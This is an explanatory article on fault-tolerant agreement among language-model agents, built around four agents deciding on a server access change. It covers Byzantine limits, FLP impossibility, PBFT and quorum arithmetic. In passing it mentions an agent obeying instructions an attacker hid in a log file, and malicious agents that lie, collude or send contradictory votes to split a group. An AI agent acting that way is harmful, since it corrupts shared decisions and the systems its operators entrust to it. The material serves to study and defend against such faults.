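# Guarantees of agreement and safety in multi-agent AI systems when some agents fail or act maliciously

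## What it means for a group of AI agents to agree and to stay safe

Fault-tolerant agreement is the problem of getting several computers or programs to settle on one decision when some of them may crash, malfunction or lie. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, have been proving theorems about it since 1980. More recently they have begun to ask the same questions about language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions, operate software tools and exchange messages. Companies now run such agents in teams, for instance on shared coding projects, and a team often needs its members to agree on one answer.

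Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, identify four features that teams of language models share with networks of computers. Each member has only its own partial information, learns about the others only through messages, works at the same time as they do, and can go wrong. The theorems about computer networks may or may not apply to language model teams, but the vocabulary does, and a small example can introduce most of it.

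Suppose four language-model agents, A, B, C and D, look after a live server, and someone proposes giving write access to a maintenance account that can only read data. Each agent inspects the request, forms a view, exchanges messages with the other three, and decides whether to approve. Each agent that approves then carries out its part of the change. A alters the account, B updates the standby copy of the server, C adjusts the firewall and D resets the monitoring. If only two of them go ahead, the server ends up half changed, which may well be worse than making the full change or none at all. One of the four may be faulty, and nobody knows in advance which. In standard notation, n = 4 and f = 1, where n is the number of agents and f is the largest number of them that may be faulty.

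Nearly the same choice has come up in databases for decades. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) describes it as the "transaction commit problem", in which several machines that have worked on a transaction must all install its results or all discard them.

### Agreement, validity and termination

A protocol is the set of rules by which the agents exchange messages and reach a decision. In *What is Consensus?*, Nayak and Abraham (2019) give the usual requirements for a protocol. An agent "decides" when it irrevocably outputs a value. Agreement means that no two non-faulty agents decide on different values. Termination means that every non-faulty agent eventually decides. Validity means that if all the non-faulty agents start out favouring the same value, the group must choose it.

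Validity looks like an afterthought, but without it the problem is trivial. Four agents that reject every request always agree and always terminate.

Researchers use several versions of validity. Weak validity restricts the result only when no agent is faulty. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a stricter version in an experiment where agents had to settle on a number between 0 and 50 that some non-faulty agent had proposed at the start. For a choice between approving and rejecting, this version adds nothing to Nayak and Abraham's, because if the non-faulty agents are split, each option already has the support of at least one of them. The two versions differ when agents choose among numbers. If three non-faulty agents start from 10, 20 and 30, they could all settle on 47 and satisfy Nayak and Abraham's condition, which restricts the result only when the non-faulty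 agents start with the same value, but they would fail the stricter one.

Agreement, as defined above, covers only the non-faulty agents. If A approves a change to the account, makes it and then crashes, B, C and D can reject the change without violating agreement, because A counts as faulty, but the account stays altered. Nayak and Abraham describe a stronger requirement, uniform agreement, which also covers agents that decide and then crash. It makes sense only for agents that follow the rules until they stop, because an agent that lies can claim to have decided anything.

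### How an agent can fail

In a crash fault, an agent stops and sends nothing more, as D would if its process ran out of memory. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) ranks crash faults as the mildest kind. Omission faults, where an agent follows the rules but some of the messages it sends or should receive go missing, are more serious. Byzantine faults are the most severe, because an agent may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with other faulty agents. The paper divides Byzantine faults by whether agents can sign their messages with signatures nobody else can forge.

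The term "Byzantine fault" comes from a parable in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault need not be malicious. D has one if it obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a log file, but also if a software bug scrambles its votes. A protocol that tolerates f Byzantine faults must work whatever the f faulty agents do, so nobody needs to predict their behavior. However, f is itself an assumption, and a protocol designed for one faulty agent has no guarantees when there are two.

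Equivocation, which means sending contradictory messages to different agents in the same step, is the Byzantine behaviour that causes most of the trouble. Suppose A and C favour the change, B opposes it, and each agent follows the majority of the four votes, treating a tie as a rejection. D tells A that it approves and tells B and C that it rejects. A counts three votes to one and approves, while B and C count two against two and reject. All three have followed the rules, but the server is left half changed. In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) attribute the field's best-known limit, that faulty agents must number fewer than a third of the group, to equivocation.

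### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of properties one might want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Agreement and validity are safety properties because they forbid conflicting decisions and decisions that break the validity condition. Termination is a liveness property.

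In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness formally. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that have it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P, so the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation in P, so the good thing can still happen however long the wait has been. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

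A safety property therefore can never require anything to happen. If the four agents exchange messages about the server forever without deciding, no two of them ever hold conflicting decisions, and none ever makes an invalid one. The protocol is safe but useless, because the request is never resolved.

Less extreme designs face the same tension. Engineers usually set a quorum, the number of agents that must support a decision before it counts. If the four agents need a quorum of four, conflicting decisions are impossible because a non-faulty agent supports only one option. However, a single crash then blocks every decision. If the quorum is two, the group can still decide after a crash, but A and C may approve the change while B and D reject it.

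Nobody can ever observe a violation of liveness, because a system that hasn't decided after ten hours might still decide later. Real systems therefore set deadlines. Strictly speaking, "decide within 50 rounds" is a safety property, because an operator can tell at the end of round 50 whether the system has failed. Berdoz and colleagues use this cut-off in their experiment and count timeouts as a loss of liveness. This usage is common, and harmless as long as readers keep the deadline in mind.

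### Two meanings of "safe"

A protocol is safe if it never produces the outcomes that its specification forbids, such as two conflicting decisions. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of "safe" in discussions of AI, which is that a system does no serious harm. The protocol is still safe if all four agents approve the change to the maintenance account by the rules and thereby let an intruder overwrite the customer database. Conversely, if the request had been to rename a log file, a split decision would have violated agreement but hurt nobody.

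In the original Byzantine generals problem, Lamport and colleagues required that the loyal generals all adopt the same plan and that a few traitors could not make them adopt a bad one. They did not define a bad plan, writing that "we do not attempt to do so", and settled for a robust way of combining opinions, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argued that in that case neither choice could be called bad. This is reasonable if the loyal generals' opinions are a good guide to the truth, but it gives no protection when most of them are wrong.

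*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) builds its analysis on a case similar to that of the four agents. Several AI validators examine a request to give a service account write access to a production system. They all identify themselves correctly, answer in time, sign what they should and tell everyone the same thing. They approve the request, and the change breaches a boundary meant to isolate the system. He and Yu call such a misjudgement by an agent that follows the rules an epistemic fault.

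One way to try to close the gap is to make harmlessness part of the validity condition, so that the group may approve only changes that pass a stated test. Such protocols exist and work well where every agent can run the same mechanical check and get the same answer. He and Yu see two difficulties. First, whether a change is acceptable may depend too much on context, be too vaguely specified, or take too many resources to check mechanically, which is why language models are used to judge it. Second, even a correct verdict under the stated test prevents harm only if the test captures everything that matters. For example, a rule against granting write access to outside contractors does not stop an attacker who uses an employee's stolen password.

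### Two meanings of "accountable"

The word "accountable" is similarly ambiguous. In protocol design, it concerns evidence of rule-breaking. Suppose D equivocates by telling A that it approves and B that it rejects. If the messages are unsigned, an outsider who hears both reports cannot tell whether D sent both messages or A or B is lying. With unforgeable signatures, the two messages prove that D sent both, whatever anyone else claims. Nayak and Abraham describe a related device, the decision certificate, which is a bundle of signed messages that anyone can check later, even people who took no part. In one protocol they mention, a certificate needs n − f signatures, which would be three for the four agents. A certificate proves what the group decided. A protocol also has accountable safety if, whenever two conflicting decisions occur, the evidence identifies, with proof, a stated number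 of the agents that broke the rules.

In law and ordinary speech, holding a person or firm accountable means making them answer for harm by explaining it, paying for it, or perhaps stopping what caused it. Signatures help only partly with this. They tie a message to a cryptographic key, but somebody still has to establish who ran the agent that held the key, who chose the model, and who decided that three approvals were enough to change a live server. If all four agents follow the protocol and the approved change destroys data, the protocol has no rule-breaker to expose, though the customers who lost the data may still have a good claim against someone. It is also possible to prove that an equivocating agent broke the protocol when its lies had no effect and so caused no harm.

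### What the agents may assume about delay

If D has been silent for a minute, it may have crashed or may still be reading the logs. Whether the other three can tell which depends on what they can assume about delay, and the theory uses three such assumptions.

In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time limit. If D's message hasn't arrived by then, A, B and C know that D has failed and can go on without it. In an asynchronous system, every message arrives eventually but there is no time limit, so the three can never tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Fischer and colleagues proved that in this setting no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash. In a partially synchronous system, delays may be arbitrarily long for a while, but from some point on a limit holds. The agents don't know when that point has come.

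The synchronous assumption is attractive but risky. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that a cautious limit of ten minutes may always hold but causes long waits whenever something fails, while a limit of a tenth of a second will sometimes be wrong, which can break a protocol whose safety depends on it. This can happen even when every agent is honest. In the earlier example, A and C vote for the change and B votes against it. Suppose D is honest this time and votes to reject, and its message reaches A just inside the limit and B just outside it. A counts two votes against two and rejects the change, while B, which has stopped waiting for D, counts two to one in favor and approves it. Choosing a limit is harder with language-model agents, since the same agent may answer one request in seconds and work on the next for half an hour.

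Partial synchrony has become the usual basis for practical systems because it lets a protocol stay safe however late messages are, while guaranteeing a decision only once delays settle. Dwork and colleagues observed that a protocol that is safe in every run where delays eventually settle is also safe in runs where they never do. Any violation would occur at a definite moment, and delays could still settle afterwards, so the same violation would appear in a run already assumed to be safe.

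### What proofs and experiments can establish

A proof about agreement covers every possible behaviour of the faulty agents, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only while its assumptions hold: at most f faulty agents, delays of the stated kind, and non-faulty agents that follow the protocol. Applying it to language models requires a further argument that they meet those assumptions. Experiments test actual models, but their results apply only to the models, tasks and attacks tested. Berdoz and colleagues, for instance, used two sizes of one model family and a single attack strategy, and their faulty agents could not equivocate. The same limitation applies to tests of new protocols and to simulations that trace harm back to an agent. Legal responsibility for that harm depends on rules that neither theorems nor tests can supply. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), groups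 built on a small language model sometimes failed to agree on a number even though theory guaranteed that agreement was achievable. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but does not guarantee that agents told to reach agreement will find it by themselves.

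## Proofs about how many malicious agents a group can withstand

In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that agents that do not sign their messages can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3f + 1 of them, where f is the number that may be malicious. Tolerating one malicious agent takes four agents in total, and tolerating 33 takes 100. Lamport has written that before this result, people generally assumed that three computers could cope with one faulty one, presumably because the two good ones could outvote it. The limit applies even if every message arrives promptly.

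### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to one agent telling the others its vote. The non-faulty receivers must all record the same vote for the sender, even if the sender is lying, and if the sender is non-faulty, they must record the vote it actually sent. If the agents can do this for every vote, the non-faulty ones all end up with the same list, and they agree if they apply the same rule to it. Conversely, a group that can reach agreement can also pass on a single vote, by having the sender tell everyone and then agreeing on what it heard. So if three agents cannot pass on one vote reliably, they cannot reach agreement either.

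The sender, A, tells receivers B and C whether it approves the change to the maintenance account. B and C then tell each other what A said. One of the three may be faulty, so there are three cases to compare.

| Faulty agent | A tells B | A tells C | C's report to B of what A said | B's report to C of what A said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | approve | approve | reject (a lie) | approve |
| A | approve | reject | reject | approve |
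| B | reject | reject | reject | approve (a lie) |

B receives "approve" from A and "reject" from C in two cases. In the first, C is faulty and A is honest, so B has to record "approve". In the second, A is faulty, but B can't tell the cases apart, so it records "approve" again.

C has the same problem. If B is faulty, C hears "reject" from A and "approve" from B, and must record "reject" because A is honest. C hears the same messages when A is faulty, so it records "reject" then too. A faulty A can therefore make B record "approve" and C record "reject", even though both followed the rules.

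B and C cannot resolve this by exchanging more messages. The argument above is informal, and Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of such arguments because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues gave a rigorous proof that covers any number of rounds. They construct the three cases message by message, including reports of reports, such as B's claim that C claimed that A approved. At every step, the faulty agent sends what an honest agent in its place would have sent in one of the other cases. Induction on the length of these reports then shows that B can never tell whether A or C is lying, and C can never tell whether A or B is lying.

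### Larger groups

The impossibility result for three agents extends to larger groups in which at least a third of the agents are liars. Suppose a protocol let six agents tolerate two liars. Three agents could run it by playing two roles each. A single liar among the three would control only two roles, which the protocol can tolerate. All the honest roles would therefore agree, and each honest agent could adopt the result its own roles had reached. Three agents would then have tolerated one liar, which is impossible. The same argument works for n agents and f liars whenever n is from 3 to 3f, because the n roles can always be split among three agents with at most f roles each.

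Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't let a group withstand more traitors. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he orders. If three generals could manage this with one traitor among them, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so their times can't lead one to attack and the other to retreat. The three generals would then reach exact agreement with one traitor among them, which the earlier proof rules out.

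With four agents, one extra round of messages is enough for the three honest agents to agree. In the earlier example, A and C favoured the change, B opposed it, and D split the group by telling A that it approved and telling B and C that it rejected. Suppose A, B and C now tell each other what D told them, and each takes the majority of the three reports. Each has two reports of "reject" and one of "approve", so all three record D as rejecting. They count two votes for the change and two against, and leave the server alone. D also gains nothing by lying about someone else's vote, because the voter's own message and the other honest agent's relay form a majority.

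For larger f, the agents relay reports of reports for f + 1 rounds. Passing on a single vote can take (n−1)(n−2)…(n−f−1) messages, which is 3,024 for ten agents of which three may be faulty. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) found a method for unsigned messages that needs more rounds, 4f + 4, but whose communication grows only as the fifth power of n.

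### What signatures change

The three-agent proof depends on C's ability to misquote A. If A signs its vote and nobody can forge the signature, C cannot show B a rejection that A never signed. A can still lie by signing both an approval and a rejection. But when B and C exchange their copies, they see that A has contradicted itself and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues showed that in a synchronous network, signatures let loyal generals agree on a commander's order no matter how many of the others are traitors.

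The method must prevent votes from arriving too late to be forwarded. Suppose the agents stop after a fixed number of rounds, and a faulty agent A stays silent until the last one, when it sends a signed vote to approve to B alone. B now has a vote that C lacks, and no time remains to pass it on. In Dolev and Strong's protocol, a vote that arrives in round k counts only if k different agents have signed it. A vote accepted in round f + 1 therefore carries f + 1 signatures. Since at most f agents are faulty, at least one signature comes from a non-faulty agent, which has already sent the vote to everybody. If the vote arrives earlier, the recipient still has time to sign and forward it. Each agent forwards at most two different votes, since two are enough to show that the sender contradicted itself, so the total number of messages grows only as n².

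Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee to finish in f rounds, even if agents sign their messages and the faulty ones do nothing worse than fail to pass messages on. The proof starts with a run in which A approves and everyone is honest, then alters one message at a time until A sends nothing. With only f rounds, f faulty agents are enough to hide each alteration from at least one honest agent. That agent's decision therefore stays the same, and the other honest agents have to agree with it. A run in which A rejects can be altered in the same way until it reaches the same run in which A sends nothing. The group must therefore decide the same thing whether A approved or rejected, which violates the condition that it record an honest sender's vote.

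A deterministic protocol needs 34 rounds to guarantee agreement when up to 33 agents may be malicious. Randomised protocols can need far fewer on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* gives one that takes an expected 10 rounds against an attacker who chooses which agents to corrupt in advance, and 16 against one who chooses while the protocol runs. It tolerates f faulty agents out of 2f + 1, the most possible in this setting.

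That limit is consistent with the claim that signatures work against any number of traitors, because the claim concerns a single sender's order, not a vote among equals. Suppose A and B vote to approve, C and D vote to reject, and two of the four are faulty but still follow the protocol. Validity requires the group to choose whatever all the non-faulty agents favour, so it must approve if C and D are faulty and reject if A and B are. The messages are the same in both cases, so agents cannot tell the cases apart even with signatures. A vote therefore requires an honest majority.

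Signatures also help when agents cannot all contact each other directly, as when a team sends every message through a coordinator. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages work as long as the honest agents are connected through other honest agents, though they may need more rounds. Their unsigned method needs many separate routes between agents, and with only 3f + 1 agents, everyone must be able to reach everyone else directly. Neither method helps two honest agents whose only link is a faulty coordinator, because it can withhold their messages.

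### Why the one-third limit returns when messages may be late

Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer raise the number of malicious agents a group can tolerate. Dwork and colleagues proved that tolerating f malicious agents again requires a group of at least 3f + 1.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and one may be faulty. If C has crashed and A and B both favour the change, they have to decide without C. They have to approve, because C might be honest, agree with them, and just be slow. Say this takes them ten minutes. By the same reasoning, if A has crashed and B and C both oppose the change, they reject it, also within ten minutes.

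Now suppose that no agent has crashed, A favours the change, C opposes it, and messages between A and C take more than ten minutes. B is faulty and behaves towards A exactly as if it favoured the change and had heard nothing from C, and towards C exactly as if it opposed the change and had heard nothing from A. A therefore approves the change and C rejects it.

B signed both conflicting versions of its messages with its own key, so it forged nothing. A and C could expose B by comparing messages, but they decide before they can do so. In a synchronous network, they could have waited for each other's messages before deciding. The proof extends to larger groups by replacing each agent with a set of up to f agents.

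Relying on synchrony also makes decisions hard to check later. Dolev and Strong's rule depends on the round in which a vote arrived, so an operator or auditor who was not present cannot apply it by reading the signed messages the next day.

### Quorum intersection

Practical protocols for partially synchronous networks usually rely on quorums, and a counting argument shows how large a quorum should be. If each quorum contains q of the n agents, any two quorums share at least 2q − n agents, because their sizes add up to 2q but together they can include at most n different agents.

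Since a non-faulty agent supports only one option, conflicting decisions are impossible if every two quorums share at least one such agent. Up to f of the shared agents may be faulty, so the overlap has to be larger than f:

2q − n > f

The group must also be able to form a quorum when all f faulty agents stay silent, which requires

q ≤ n − f

Substituting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the first condition gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f, the same limit as before. Pease and colleagues already used this kind of counting in 1980, noting that two sets with more than (n + f)/2 members each must share more than f members.

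For the four agents looking after the server, f = 1 and q = 3. Any two quorums share at least two agents, of which at most one is faulty, and if one agent is silent, the other three can still decide. With three agents and f = 1, a quorum can have only two members, since one agent may be silent. Two quorums may then share only one agent, and that agent may be lying.

With n = 100 agents, of which up to f = 33 may be faulty, the quorum is 67. Any two quorums share at least 34 agents, so at least one shared agent is non-faulty, and the 67 non-faulty agents are exactly enough for a quorum. If 34 agents were faulty, they could join 33 non-faulty agents to approve a request and the other 33 to reject it, reaching a quorum both times. They could also prevent a decision by staying silent, because the remaining 66 agents would be one short of a quorum.

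An operator who worries more about conflicting decisions than about delay can choose a larger quorum. With q = 80, any two quorums share at least 60 agents, so 59 malicious agents cannot produce conflicting decisions, but the group cannot decide if 21 agents stop responding.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this arithmetic into a protocol that became the model for most later ones. It runs 3f + 1 copies, or replicas, of a service such as a file store. One replica, the primary, puts the users' requests in order, and the other replicas check it. The protocol has three steps:

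1. In the pre-prepare step, the primary gives the request a sequence number and announces it to the other replicas.
2. In the prepare step, each replica that accepts the announcement tells all the others. A replica counts as "prepared" once it has the announcement and matching messages from 2f replicas other than the primary. Together with the primary that makes a quorum of 2f + 1.
3. In the commit step, each prepared replica says so to all the others. A replica that has 2f + 1 matching commit messages carries out the request, once it has finished all those with lower numbers.

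The user accepts a result when f + 1 replicas report it, because at least one of them must be honest. With four replicas, f is one, so the quorum is three and the user waits for two matching replies.

After the prepare step, no other request can get the same number under the same primary, because the two quorums would share an honest replica that would have had to support both requests. The commit step protects requests if the primary fails. When replicas have waited too long for a request, they vote to replace the primary, and the new one collects reports from 2f + 1 replicas about what they had prepared. If any replica has carried out a request, at least f + 1 honest replicas must have prepared it. These two groups add up to 3f + 2, one more than the total number of replicas, so at least one honest replica is in both and its report carries the request over to the new primary. Without the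 commit step, only one replica might have prepared the request, and the new primary might never receive its report.

The replicas stay consistent no matter how late messages arrive. Users eventually get their answers, provided delays don't keep growing faster than the replicas' waiting times, which double with each failed attempt in a row to replace the primary. Faulty replicas can't stall the group forever by taking turns as primary, because the role rotates and at most f of them can hold it in a row.

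Castro and Liskov built a file system on the protocol and found it only 3% slower than a standard one with no replicas. That figure covers only normal operation, because their software could not yet replace a failed primary.

The protocol also requires every honest replica to be deterministic: it must produce the same result from the same state and request. A language model that chooses its words partly at random does not meet this condition as it stands. For values that would otherwise differ between replicas, such as the time a file changed, Castro and Liskov had the primary propose a value and the replicas agree on it, but the replicas still need a fixed way to check whether the value is acceptable. The protocol does not stop a faulty user with write permission from filling a shared file with garbage, which the honest replicas will all store. A faulty replica can also leak any data it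 holds.

### Agents that break the rules only when it pays

The proofs so far assume that each agent either follows the protocol or may do anything. Agents that work for different owners may not fit either description. In a backup service whose members store each other's files, for example, every member would be better off using the others' disks without offering its own. If each selfish member counts as Byzantine, f may be as large as n, and the theorems then provide no guarantees.

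*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) separates the two motives. Besides Byzantine agents, its model has rational agents, which deviate only when they gain by it, and altruistic agents, which follow the protocol regardless. The paper presents a protocol, based on Castro and Liskov's, in which no rational agent does better by deviating on its own. If an agent fails to send an expected message, the others stop dealing with it. Agents also can't save effort by pretending that a proposal never reached them, because the message that reports a timeout is as long as the longest possible proposal.

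The protocol needs 3f + 2 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, one more than the usual 3f + 1. Agents take turns making proposals. If a proposal is slow to arrive, the other agents want to finish the round and move on, but the proposer would rather hold out until its proposal passes. Aiyer and colleagues therefore exclude the proposer from the steps that close the round, and the other 3f + 1 agents complete them. With one Byzantine agent, the group needs five agents, and the other four may all be selfish.

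In exchange, the designer has to know what the selfish agents want. Aiyer and colleagues assume that each selfish agent gains far more from the service than it gives up by taking part, and that it plans for the worst the Byzantine agents could do. They also assume that selfish agents do not collude, and they count any that do as Byzantine. A dozen agents told by their owner to work together would therefore count as twelve of the f Byzantine agents the system can tolerate.

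*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) addresses collusion by defining a set of strategies as k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can do better by deviating together. An example in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* shows why this is stronger than the usual requirement that no single agent can gain by deviating. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. When everyone is choosing 0, a player who switches to 1 alone loses their payoff, but two who switch together double theirs.

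Abraham and colleagues proved that k-resilient strategies exist for two standard tasks: reconstructing a secret from pieces held by different agents, and computing a joint result from private inputs. Their results hold even for two agents, provided that each prefers learning the answer to not learning it. They don't require an honest majority, because cooperating is in the agents' own interest. Unlike Byzantine agreement, this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that would give up the answer to sabotage the others.

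### Where the number f comes from

None of the Byzantine limits above provides a way to check whether at most f agents are faulty. Past performance is a poor guide because, as Pease and colleagues pointed out, their algorithm need not reveal which processors are faulty. A group of 100 agents that has agreed without trouble for a year might include 40 that an attacker controls and plans to use later. The count also excludes agents that follow the protocol but vote for a wrong answer.

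Operators therefore have to estimate f from what they know about how agents fail, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty. A group of four can tolerate one faulty agent, and if failures are independent, the chance of two or more is about 1.4%. A group of seven can tolerate two, and the chance of three or more is about 0.4%. But if all the agents run the same software and fail for the same reason, the chance that the whole group fails is 5%, regardless of its size.

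Castro and Liskov explicitly assumed that replicas fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, they suggested that replicas run different versions of the service and different operating systems, with separate passwords and administrators. Even this may not be enough, because programmers who write separate versions of the same software tend to make similar mistakes in similar places, as noted in a blog review that shares their paper's title, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020).

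Control over membership matters just as much, because if anyone can add agents to the group, an attacker can add enough to exceed any f. Aiyer and colleagues had a trusted authority decide who may join and give each member a single identity. This approach suits a student dormitory or an office but not an open network.

Even a good estimate goes out of date, because an attacker who takes over one agent a month will eventually control more than f. Castro and Liskov's later system, described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, restores replicas at regular intervals whether or not they seem faulty, so the limit applies only to failures within a short period. This helps against a slow attacker, but not against a flaw that is also in the clean copy used to restore the replicas.

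## Proofs about delayed messages and agents that stop responding

A group of agents can fail to reach a decision even if none of them lies. Fischer and colleagues proved that if even one agent might crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system. A protocol is deterministic if its agents make no random choices.

If a deterministic protocol for an asynchronous system never lets two agents decide differently and can end in either approval or rejection, it has at least one run in which no agent ever decides. In that run, at most one agent crashes and every message to a working agent arrives.

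Fischer and colleagues otherwise made the agents' task as easy as they could. The network never loses, garbles or duplicates a message. An agent can send to everyone in a single step, so a crash cannot cut a broadcast short. The group counts as successful if even one agent decides. The agents lack only clocks and a way to tell whether a silent agent has crashed. Roughgarden (2021) adds in *The Asynchronous Model and the FLP Impossibility Theorem* that signatures make no difference, since the result already holds for agents that never lie.

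### Why some run never ends

The proof imagines a scheduler, an opponent who chooses which message arrives next. The scheduler may delay any message for any length of time but must eventually deliver it. The group's state consists of what each agent remembers and which messages are still on their way. A state is open if the group could still either approve or reject, depending on what the scheduler does. It is settled if only one outcome is possible, even if no agent knows this yet. The scheduler tries to keep the state open forever.

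At least one starting state must be open. In the first of five starting states, A, B, C and D all oppose the change to the maintenance account. In each state after that, one more agent favours it, until all four do. By validity, the first state leads to rejection and the last to approval. If none of the five were open, a state settled on rejection would come right before one settled on approval, and the two would differ only in one agent's preference, say B's. But B might crash before sending anything. The other three would still have to decide, and they would decide the same way in both cases because they would see the same messages. So at least one of the two states must be open.

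From any open state, the scheduler can deliver any waiting message and still end up in an open state, provided it may deliver some other messages first. To prove this by contradiction, suppose a message m is waiting for B and delivering it always settles the outcome, however long the scheduler holds it back. Since the state is open, delivering m must settle the outcome as approval at some moments and as rejection at others. There must then be two moments, separated by the delivery of one other message, m′, at which delivering m has opposite effects. Suppose that delivering m immediately settles the outcome as rejection, while delivering m′ and then m settles it as approval.

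If m′ is addressed to a different agent, such as C, the group ends in the same state whichever message is delivered first, because B and C each receive one message and handle it independently. That state cannot be settled on both rejection and approval.

If m′ is also addressed to B, the order could matter, but only B sees it. The scheduler now delivers nothing to B. The other three have to decide without B because they can't tell whether it has crashed. Once they have decided, the scheduler can still deliver m to B, which puts the group in a state settled on rejection, or m′ and then m, which puts it in a state settled on approval. One of these contradicts the decision the three made. The assumption was therefore false, and some way of delivering m leaves the outcome open.

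The scheduler can repeat this indefinitely. It serves the agents in turn, delivering each one's oldest waiting message at a moment that keeps the state open. Every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but none ever decides. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* stresses that no agent crashes in this run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the others must be ready to go on without B.

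Fischer and colleagues also showed that agents can always reach a decision despite crashes if all the crashes happen before the protocol starts and a strict majority of agents are still running. In their protocol, each agent first waits until it has heard from enough others to form a majority, counting itself. The agents then tell one another whom they heard from, use these reports to identify the same core group, and combine that group's preferences by a fixed rule. An agent that crashes partway through could leave the others waiting for its report forever. Fischer and colleagues observed that the database protocols of their day all seemed to have such a "window of vulnerability", and their theorem implies that every asynchronous commit protocol has one.

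### What the theorem leaves intact

*Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* (Mazières, 2019) states that no protocol can combine safety, guaranteed termination and fault tolerance "without some additional assumptions". A fault-tolerant protocol can still prevent conflicting decisions in every run, however late the messages are. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that every run will finish. People often summarise the result as "safety, liveness, fault tolerance: pick two", which is less careful and wrongly suggests that a designer might have to give up safety.

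That loss may be small. The endless run requires the scheduler to time every delivery exactly right, and real networks rarely produce such exact timing. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, a blog post that works through the proof, designers can make the chance of an endless run as small as they like. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show that such problems are unsolvable in practice. They recommended more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as finishing with probability one.

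Many designers would rather have a group stall than make conflicting decisions. Mazières, who designed the agreement protocol for the payment network Stellar, argues that its members should prefer stalling. Conflicting decisions would let someone spend the same digital money twice, while a stall delays payments that would take days through ordinary banks anyway. But a stall can be hard to end. In a group with fixed membership, removing members that have stopped responding requires a group decision, which the group cannot make while stalled. Stellar avoids this by letting each member independently change the list of members whose agreement it requires.

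A designer can also guarantee that the agents finish by allowing them to settle on more than one plan. If at most one agent may crash, A and B can both announce a plan, and every agent can adopt whichever arrives first. At least one announcement will get through, so every working agent ends up with a plan, and the group has at most two. In general, f + 1 announcers leave at most f + 1 plans. Gilbert and Lynch report that a group that must always finish despite f crashes cannot guarantee fewer than f + 1 different plans. Having several plans might do for dividing up a search, but it is useless for a yes-or-no decision.

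### Tossing coins

The theorem applies only to deterministic protocols. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that agents that toss coins can reach agreement with probability one as long as fewer than half of them crash. Each round of the protocol has two steps:

1. Each agent sends its current preference to everyone and waits for n − f preferences, counting its own. If more than half of the whole group favours the same option, the agent proposes that option to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
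2. Each agent waits for n − f proposals. If more than f of them name the same option, the agent decides on it. If at least one names an option, the agent adopts it as its preference for the next round. If all are blank, the agent tosses a coin to choose its next preference.

Two agents cannot propose opposite options in the same round, because any two majorities share an agent and each agent sends everyone the same preference. If A decides to approve, at least f + 1 agents proposed approval. Every other agent waits for all but f of the proposals, so it receives at least one proposal for approval and adopts approval too. In the next round, every agent still running favours approval and decides on it.

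The coins therefore cannot cause a conflict, but they can take a long time to match. If ten agents all toss, the chance that all the coins match is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so they would need 512 such rounds on average. A scheduler that can see the coins may be able to make the wait longer. For example, it might hold back a proposal to approve until one agent has tossed "reject", then deliver it to the others.

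Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, gave the first full proof that the protocol works even against a scheduler that can read every message and every agent's memory. They showed that with n agents, the coin flips in any two consecutive rounds have at least a 1 in 2²ⁿ chance of defeating the scheduler. For ten agents, that minimum is about one in a million, though the true chance may be much higher. Ben-Or warned that the expected number of rounds could grow exponentially with the size of the group, but he showed that it stays constant if the number of faulty agents grows no faster than the square root of n.

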